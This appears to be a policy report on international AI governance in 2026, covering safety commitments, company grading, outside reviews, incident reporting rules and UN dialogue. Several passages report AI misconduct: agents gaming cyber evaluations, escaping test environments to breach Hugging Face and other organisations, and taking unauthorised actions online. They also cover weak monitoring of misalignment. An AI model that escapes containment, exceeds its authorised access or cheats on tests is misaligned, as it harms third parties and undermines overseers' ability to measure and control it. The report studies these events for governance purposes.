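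An open-source agent that AISI put in a closed test environment in 2026 still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the scores may overstate the models' ability.

Even an honest test can miss rare failures. An agent that handles all 156 tasks safely could still have a true failure rate as high as about 2%, because an agent with that rate would complete all 156 without a failure about 5% of the time. If a bank used it for a million customer requests a day, the agent could fail up to 20,000 times. The real number might be much lower, or higher if customers ask for things the testers never thought of. To find out, the bank would have to record failures during use, and governments would need some way to see those records.

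## Checks on what companies and states promised

A company can do well in government tests and still break its safety promises. Auditors can easily check whether it wrote the policy it promised, but not whether its staff follow it.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The total later rose to 20.

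The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before release. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. The strongest commitment was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit in February 2025.

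Suppose a company decides that its models must never give a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. It would test each new model against that threshold, add filters if necessary and cancel the release if the filters kept failing. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters work.

Nine months after the Paris deadline, eight of the 20 companies still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Twelve of the other 17 companies had published one. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline may have prompted some of them, but so may the new laws approaching in Europe and California.

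Some signatories are still late in publishing their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and called on Mistral to publish a full one.

For the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored companies' 12 published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Vague commitments are a more serious problem, because readers often cannot predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, almost any safeguard will satisfy a promise of "appropriate"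 safeguards.

The scores also apply only to the documents, so they may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) therefore recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

Earlier promises also had a mixed record. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. The result on weight security is hard to interpret because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public.

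Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is the most important change since Seoul. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, an exception that the Seoul text does not contain. A pledge with this condition offers little protection in a race, when people would most need it, although a company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

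### The Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations apply it (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*, 2024). After a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries, the OECD opened a public reporting system in February 2025.

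According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer questions based on the 11 actions, including questions about how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that the OECD publishes the answers but does not certify them. A developer could therefore admit that it had no procedure for reporting incidents and still appear on the OECD's list of participants.

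The first round produced 25 reports. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American policy group, lists the same total as of 4 May 2026, so participation had apparently stopped growing. OECD analysts used the first reports for one of the earliest comparisons of how AI developers say they govern themselves and manage risks. The comparison relied on the companies' own descriptions, so it could show how stated practices differed but not whether the statements were true.

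The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026. It covers AI agents and has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. The OECD (2026) said more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, and asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. The list of pledges included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Anthropic were not on it, although Anthropic had pledged to join the first round.

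Reports from organisations that use AI may reveal reliability problems that a model's developer never sees. For frontier risks, however, one detailed report from a developer that has not submitted one would be more useful than another 20 from retailers and schools.

The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts from the Évian summit in June 2026, weeks after the relaunch. The OECD can continue without them, but companies have less reason to take part if the governments that requested the reports seem to have lost interest.

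### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has published four editions of its index. For the latest, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, and averaged the experts' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

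| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
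| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area overall.

Small changes in a grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four experts had graded each area, OpenAI would have needed two of their 24 grades to be one step higher to keep its C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

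Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This probably makes the grades harsher, especially for existential safety. Recalculating the published scores without that area would raise Anthropic to B- and OpenAI to C+, but the top four companies would stay in the same order and Mistral would still be last.

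Two of the 37 indicators are also questionable. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully. The experts choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these two indicators affect a company's grade.

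Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add safety controls to suit their needs. It also argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral had no full safety framework, which an open-weight developer can publish as easily as any other.

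The index relies mostly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside reviewer who sees confidential material can test that assumption. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that strong hidden capabilities and severe misalignment were both unlikely in its models, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

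Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

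Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities will also provide less reassurance as models become stronger.

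The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with access only to the public version could not have corrected for the missing examples.

A similar difference appeared in November, when METR published a deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close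 the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for itself.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public saw less of the evidence. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the removal means readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

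Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on the company. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, although a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

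METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence. Anthropic's veto over the October review weakens that evidence, because outsiders cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked. Reviews can still improve what companies publish. After examining an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

### What governments promised

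Governments get much less of this scrutiny, and nobody appears to grade their summit promises as systematically. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. More than two years later, developers still set their own thresholds. The ministers also promised to support further editions of the International AI Safety Report, and have done so. That promise was much easier to keep because a report does not require governments to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

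Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not given Britain's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since improved, as the joint British and American tests of late 2024 show.

### For and against voluntary commitments

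The clearest advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. Sixteen companies from several continents accepted the Seoul commitments at a single summit in May 2024, while the Council of Europe convention, begun in 2019, is still not in force. But a year and a half after the summit, far fewer companies had a framework than had signed.

Supporters also expect companies and regulators to learn from published practice, and there is some evidence of this. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. Other developers can now check their own systems for the same fault. Companies and regulators learn much less from vague commitments, because nobody can tell when a company has failed to meet them.

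The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that legislators can build on them. California has since made safety frameworks a legal requirement, and the EU's code of practice covers similar ground. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. That supports the argument, but it also suggests that some companies don't act on their promises until a legal duty is near.

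Critics object that nothing happens to companies that break their promises. The eight companies that had no framework in November 2025 faced no fine. Bad publicity is the main sanction, and it probably works better on companies that market themselves as careful.

Another weakness is that companies choose their own thresholds. The index's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions, so a model could cross one without consequence. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

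Companies can also revise their promises whenever they like. Anthropic's August report alone listed updated thresholds for two kinds of risk. Some revision is sensible, because a threshold written for the models of 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. But a company may have both a good technical reason and a commercial one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one led to the change. An independent review of each change before it took effect would help, particularly if the company had to publish the old and new wording together.

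None of these audits can show what companies would have done without the commitments. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so its framework is not clearly a result of the commitments made there. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and have not published a framework, but Z.ai signed and has not published one either. The evidence that promises change behavior is therefore modest, and it is stronger for publishing documents than for giving up a release that competitors would go ahead with.

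## What cross-border incidents reveal about information-sharing

When testers miss a fault in a model, people may discover it only after the model harms somebody. Other countries can then protect themselves if those who notice the harm share what they know. Several incidents in 2026 show how this works.

| Incident | Who was affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Hugging Face, its users and other third parties | Hugging Face, 16 July |
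| Claude models enter outside systems during tests (three cases) | Three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test | People and organisations outside the test | AI Security Institute, 4 August |
| A fourth case like Anthropic's first three | Another third party | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Unreleased models help find weaknesses in cryptography | Potentially anyone who relies on the affected systems | US agencies, 2 December |

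Affected governments sometimes go public too, as Australia's did in September over an incident involving a health statistics database.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker, most of which failed, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). ITPro reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The UN scientific panel later discussed the case in its brief on AI agents.

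Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Fortune (2026). The five-day delay mattered because a victim that suspects criminals has to assume that its users' passwords are for sale. If it knows that an AI company's test caused the breach, it can instead ask that company for its logs and for the deletion of any copied data.

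It is unclear how early OpenAI could have reported the breach. Reuters' sources, quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said OpenAI did not know about it until it saw Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed the behaviour but did not realise that its agents had reached another company. OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

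OpenAI and two independent research firms published a fuller account in technical reports on 26 August, 48 days after the attack began. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still left some facts undisclosed. By then, OpenAI had identified more third parties that its agents had affected.

The FBI became involved, so at least one government knew about the case. If Hugging Face held personal data about Europeans, EU data protection law may also have required it to notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. That duty would have fallen on the victim, which at first could not name the attacker.

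### The cases Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's admission probably helped reveal other cases. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of the company's test records. In three cases, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

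In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The incidents were partly due to human error, but Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

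Outside investigators can check this judgement to some extent. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two sides can extend. METR may read test records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. In the weeks after the July breach, Hugging Face's users had no comparable outside check and depended on what two companies chose to publish.

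On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Government testers can therefore also cause incidents, and the people affected may live in a country with no link to the test.

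### Selection, self-disclosure and the missing denominator

These cases are a poor sample of what went wrong in 2026, because known victims are likely to be better equipped than the average victim. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to reconstruct thousands of automated actions. A small hospital or a town council might never have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal.

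Anthropic's cases have a different bias, because they became public only after the company searched for them. Its first search covered 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million records found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and might look safer than Anthropic.

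The two searches also show why nobody can calculate a meaningful incident rate. The same four cases amount to about one in 35,000 when divided by 141,000 records, but about one in 120 million when divided by 481 million. The smaller set is the better basis for estimating the danger of tests in which a model might reach the internet, but neither rate applies to everyday use, where models normally have their safeguards on. Other developers would have to count their records in the same way before anyone could compare their rates.

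Companies also decide when to disclose and how much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence from these operations with authorities and industry partners. That may have worked well for police forces with a contact at the company, but a victim's government might not have heard about a December case until the public report nine months later.

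These problems carry over into public databases. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's later timeline put the start two days earlier. One such error is minor, but similar errors across many entries would distort measurements of how quickly companies detect attacks.

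### Four definitions of an incident

Legal reporting duties could reduce reliance on voluntary disclosure, but only for events that the law treats as incidents. The EU, California and New York have binding rules for developers of advanced models, though New York's do not apply until 1 January 2027. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is voluntary and offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, to make different countries' records easier to compare.

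| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority |
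| New York, RAISE Act | Largely follows California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Oversight office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
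| OECD framework | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of rights; also covers "hazards" that could plausibly lead to such harm | None | Whichever body adopts the framework |

The American definitions focus on physical injury and catastrophe. The OECD's definition is the broadest because it includes less serious harm and near misses. An event could therefore appear in the OECD's statistics even if no company had a duty to report it.

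California's reporting duty can still cover events that hurt nobody, because it includes a clause on deception. The clause sensibly excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, since developers would otherwise have to report their own successful experiments. But a developer must therefore judge what a test was designed to do before it knows whether it has to report.

### The July breach under each definition

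Suppose that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach on 16 July, as Reuters' sources suggested, and that all four sets of rules were in force.

| Rules | Would the breach count? | Latest report date if so |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies | 31 July |
| New York | Probably not, for the same reason | 19 July |
| EU | Arguably | 21 July |
| OECD | Yes | None |

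The theft of data and credentials does not meet California's clauses on death and injury, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic. Whether the deception clause applies is less clear. The models escaped an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, during a test of hacking rather than of escape. But the clause also requires deception of the developer and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a state official and a company lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether the incident met either requirement.

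The EU's definition fits better, since exposing credentials may breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Whether the duty covers a company's own tests is a harder question, and lawyers already dispute it. OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which gives the Commission a stronger argument that the duty applies, although the Commission could not yet enforce it in July.

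The EU deadline also depends on when OpenAI knew. If it knew on 13 July, the deadline would have been 18 July, three days before the company publicly confirmed its role. OpenAI may have told officials in confidence earlier, so the public dates do not prove that it missed the deadline.

The OECD's monitor recorded the case because an AI system had directly caused a hacking incident. Researchers can study that record, but it does not get a warning to the people affected.

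Even a report that met every deadline might not have reached another country's government. California's law lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to notify the victim's government if it is outside the rule-maker's jurisdiction. If the agents had breached a hospital in Peru, a report under the American laws would have gone to an office in Sacramento or New York, and the Peruvian health ministry might have learned of the breach from the news.

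### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses

The definitions work even less well for a discovery that has not yet harmed anyone. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had "promptly" reported the flaws to the US government. They also consulted it on what to disclose and when. No reporting duty in California, New York or the EU clearly covered the discovery, although it fits the OECD's idea of a hazard.

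Other states learned about it gradually.

| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed, before 2 December | US government | Received reports from the companies |
| 2 December | Public | US agencies disclosed that weaknesses existed, without naming any algorithm |
| By 3 December | Britain | Had a classified briefing from its US partner |
| 3 December | Germany | Saw no immediate large-scale threat but was still reviewing the claims |
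| 4 December | European Commission and EU governments | Consulted internally and with each other |
| 5 December | Public | The companies confirmed their findings but withheld the methods |

Britain was better placed than most countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre could confirm that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the agency would not explain why the details were secret, and referred that question to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

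EU countries worried that the United States was not giving them full information. Politico described officials who had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts, according to a summary in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to receive the most important information late. The reports do not rule out that some of these governments received confidential briefings they could not mention.

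Some American companies had more information. EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* reported that Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that his company had been "briefed on something". The next day, Germany's cyber agency was still reviewing claims that somebody had broken encryption. Cloudflare protects many websites, so briefing it early made practical sense, but a national agency responsible for government networks has an equally good reason to know.

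The companies are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported or how long Britain waited. The delay could matter because adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, as the NSA warned in a statement described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A foreign ministry that kept using a weak method while others quietly replaced it may have exposed messages that will still be sensitive in ten years.

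For most users, the immediate advice did not depend on the missing details. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to switch to newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and it published its guidance so organisations in other countries could follow it too. But replacing cryptography takes years, and an agency that does not know which algorithm is weak cannot easily decide which systems to replace first.

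Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that German authorities did not rule out shortening theirs. The two countries may have started with different plans, but Britain could draw on a briefing whose contents other governments may not have had.

### Public reports and confidential channels

The July cases provide the best evidence for public reporting. Hugging Face could not have told the responsible developer in private, because it did not know who that was. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI found out from Hugging Face's public post. Public reports also reach countries that have no security partnership with the United States, and let researchers question a company's account.

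The case for some secrecy is clearest in cryptography, where a published method could help an attacker long before hospitals, banks and governments had replaced the affected systems. Anthropic had previously been more open about less dangerous findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks that did not affect any system in use. In late November the company published a theoretical attack on newer standards after sharing it with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. It was reasonable to become more secretive as the danger to working systems increased.

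Secrecy did not prevent alarm, however. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while three US agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. Bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies' joint statement three days later was partly an attempt to stop the confusion. Vague public warnings can therefore do some damage themselves, and a single agreed message on the first day would probably have done less.

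Besides protecting methods, confidential reporting may make companies more willing to admit near misses, because competitors and lawyers cannot read the reports. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests for similar reasons, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary. Foreign regulators will be able to learn from the patterns in it, but an annual summary cannot warn them about an attack in progress.

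A confidential channel also gives its owner a great deal of power. The NSA protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, so it could benefit if other countries kept using weak cryptography. Nothing published so far shows that it delayed a warning for this reason, but other governments would find it hard to prove that it had not. The same doubt would apply to any incident channel between the United States and China. Domestic oversight is limited too. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Axios compared the NSA's control over unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

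Governments could decide how widely to share information according to its use. Everyone benefits from knowing that an incident happened, which kinds of systems are at risk and what protective steps to take, and these details rarely help an attacker much. The name of a weak algorithm is more sensitive, but national cyber agencies need it to plan. Governments could share the method of attacking the algorithm only with the few people who have to verify it.

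The choice is difficult for the middle category. If 50 agencies knew which algorithm was weak, a leak would be much more likely, and some agencies might try to exploit the weakness. But if only two knew, the rest would have to plan without that information. A fixed date for wider disclosure would be a workable compromise. Software researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Cryptography would need a longer period, but with even a one-year limit, Germany or Peru would know when to expect an answer, which they could not learn from the December announcements.

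## What governments have accepted and refused at summits and the United Nations

A fixed date for disclosing dangerous findings would require governments' agreement, and their record at summits and the United Nations gives some idea of what they will accept. Most have endorsed general statements about AI risk, but the few attempts to go further have drawn fewer signatures or a divided vote.

### The summits since Bletchley

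| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Place of safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government present | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | One item in a list that starts with wider access |
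| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | One theme among several, with voluntary initiatives only |

At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but promised little beyond research and further meetings. Ministers in Seoul went further and promised shared risk thresholds. China took part in their session but did not sign.

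The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

The New Delhi declaration won the most support, and it contained no commitment that a signatory could clearly break. Four summits are too few to prove that winning broader support means weakening the text, particularly as each host chose its own agenda and guest list. But the pattern fits what happened at the UN later in the year.

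The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists the Swiss government's two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development of AI. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying them out, with a budget of about six million francs. Safety will therefore be on the agenda, though probably less prominently than at Bletchley.

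Barbados has since hosted a smaller meeting outside the series that put safety first again, the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which closed on 23 November 2026. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have none, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. It has no more legal force than the Bletchley text, but it is evidence that poorer countries can pursue both safety and development.

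### What resolution 79/325 allows

The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. A month later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the two would give every country a seat at the table and reduce fragmentation, according to the UN transcript.

The resolution lists topics that governments may discuss in the Dialogue, including safety, human rights and human oversight. The United Nations links the Dialogue's themes to items on this list, including gaps in capacity, the social and ethical effects of AI, and open-source software and models.

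Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the Dialogue has no power to negotiate a treaty, inspect a laboratory or order a company to do anything. If the same image-recognition model sorts X-rays in a hospital and picks out targets for a drone, delegates may discuss its mistakes on X-rays but not its targeting. Guterres has to pursue his proposed treaty on lethal autonomous weapons elsewhere.

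These limits probably explain why nobody demanded a vote, but the agreement did not last long. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the panel may not even recommend policies, the American objection seems to be more about what such a panel might lead to than about what this one may do.

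### The Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue's first full session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, had a plenary for each of four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- bridging the AI divide between countries
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Most of the world's governments attended the AI for Good 2026 Summit. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counts over 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, slightly more than the official summary that CADE reported. The seniority of the delegations is a better sign of commitment than the number of countries. More than 60 ministers attended, but the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, whose speech emphasised adoption and economic growth, as Tanner and colleagues report. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against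 a race to the bottom.

Guterres used the opening to propose a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. Governments did not have to respond, because the session's only formal product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The 18-page summary, published on 8 September, is not binding.

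The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice by the UN's technology office (UN ODET), describes one as the view that AI holds great promise but also has wide-ranging implications, and another as the persistence of divides in computing power, skills and institutions. No government would object to either. The co-chairs also said that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI, as well as access to it. This point is more specific, because it implies that somebody should pay for training and institutions. Child protection also came up repeatedly and may be the most promising subject for early agreement.

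Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped the Geneva meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported before the talks. The phrase refers to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The meeting failed to achieve that, but it was an unreasonable standard for two days of talks under a mandate that excluded negotiation.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, make a more modest case for the Geneva meeting. Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. They call the meeting "an important first step" that produced a roadmap in a year of severe political division. They led the safety discussions, so they have an interest in thinking so, but they also acknowledge gaps. The panel's scientists have no formal channel into the Dialogue, and poorer countries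 need a trust fund to attend, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want a common safety baseline built from existing texts, such as the OECD principles and the Seoul commitments, and a few cross-border trials in which regulators test systems together.

Others who discussed the results with Tanner and colleagues found the meeting abstract and the way forward unclear, but several of them saw it as the first real opportunity for governments from the global South to shape AI governance. Both judgements can hold, because a general discussion is progress for a country that had never had a say, even if another agreement in principle offers little to a government that has already signed three summit declarations.

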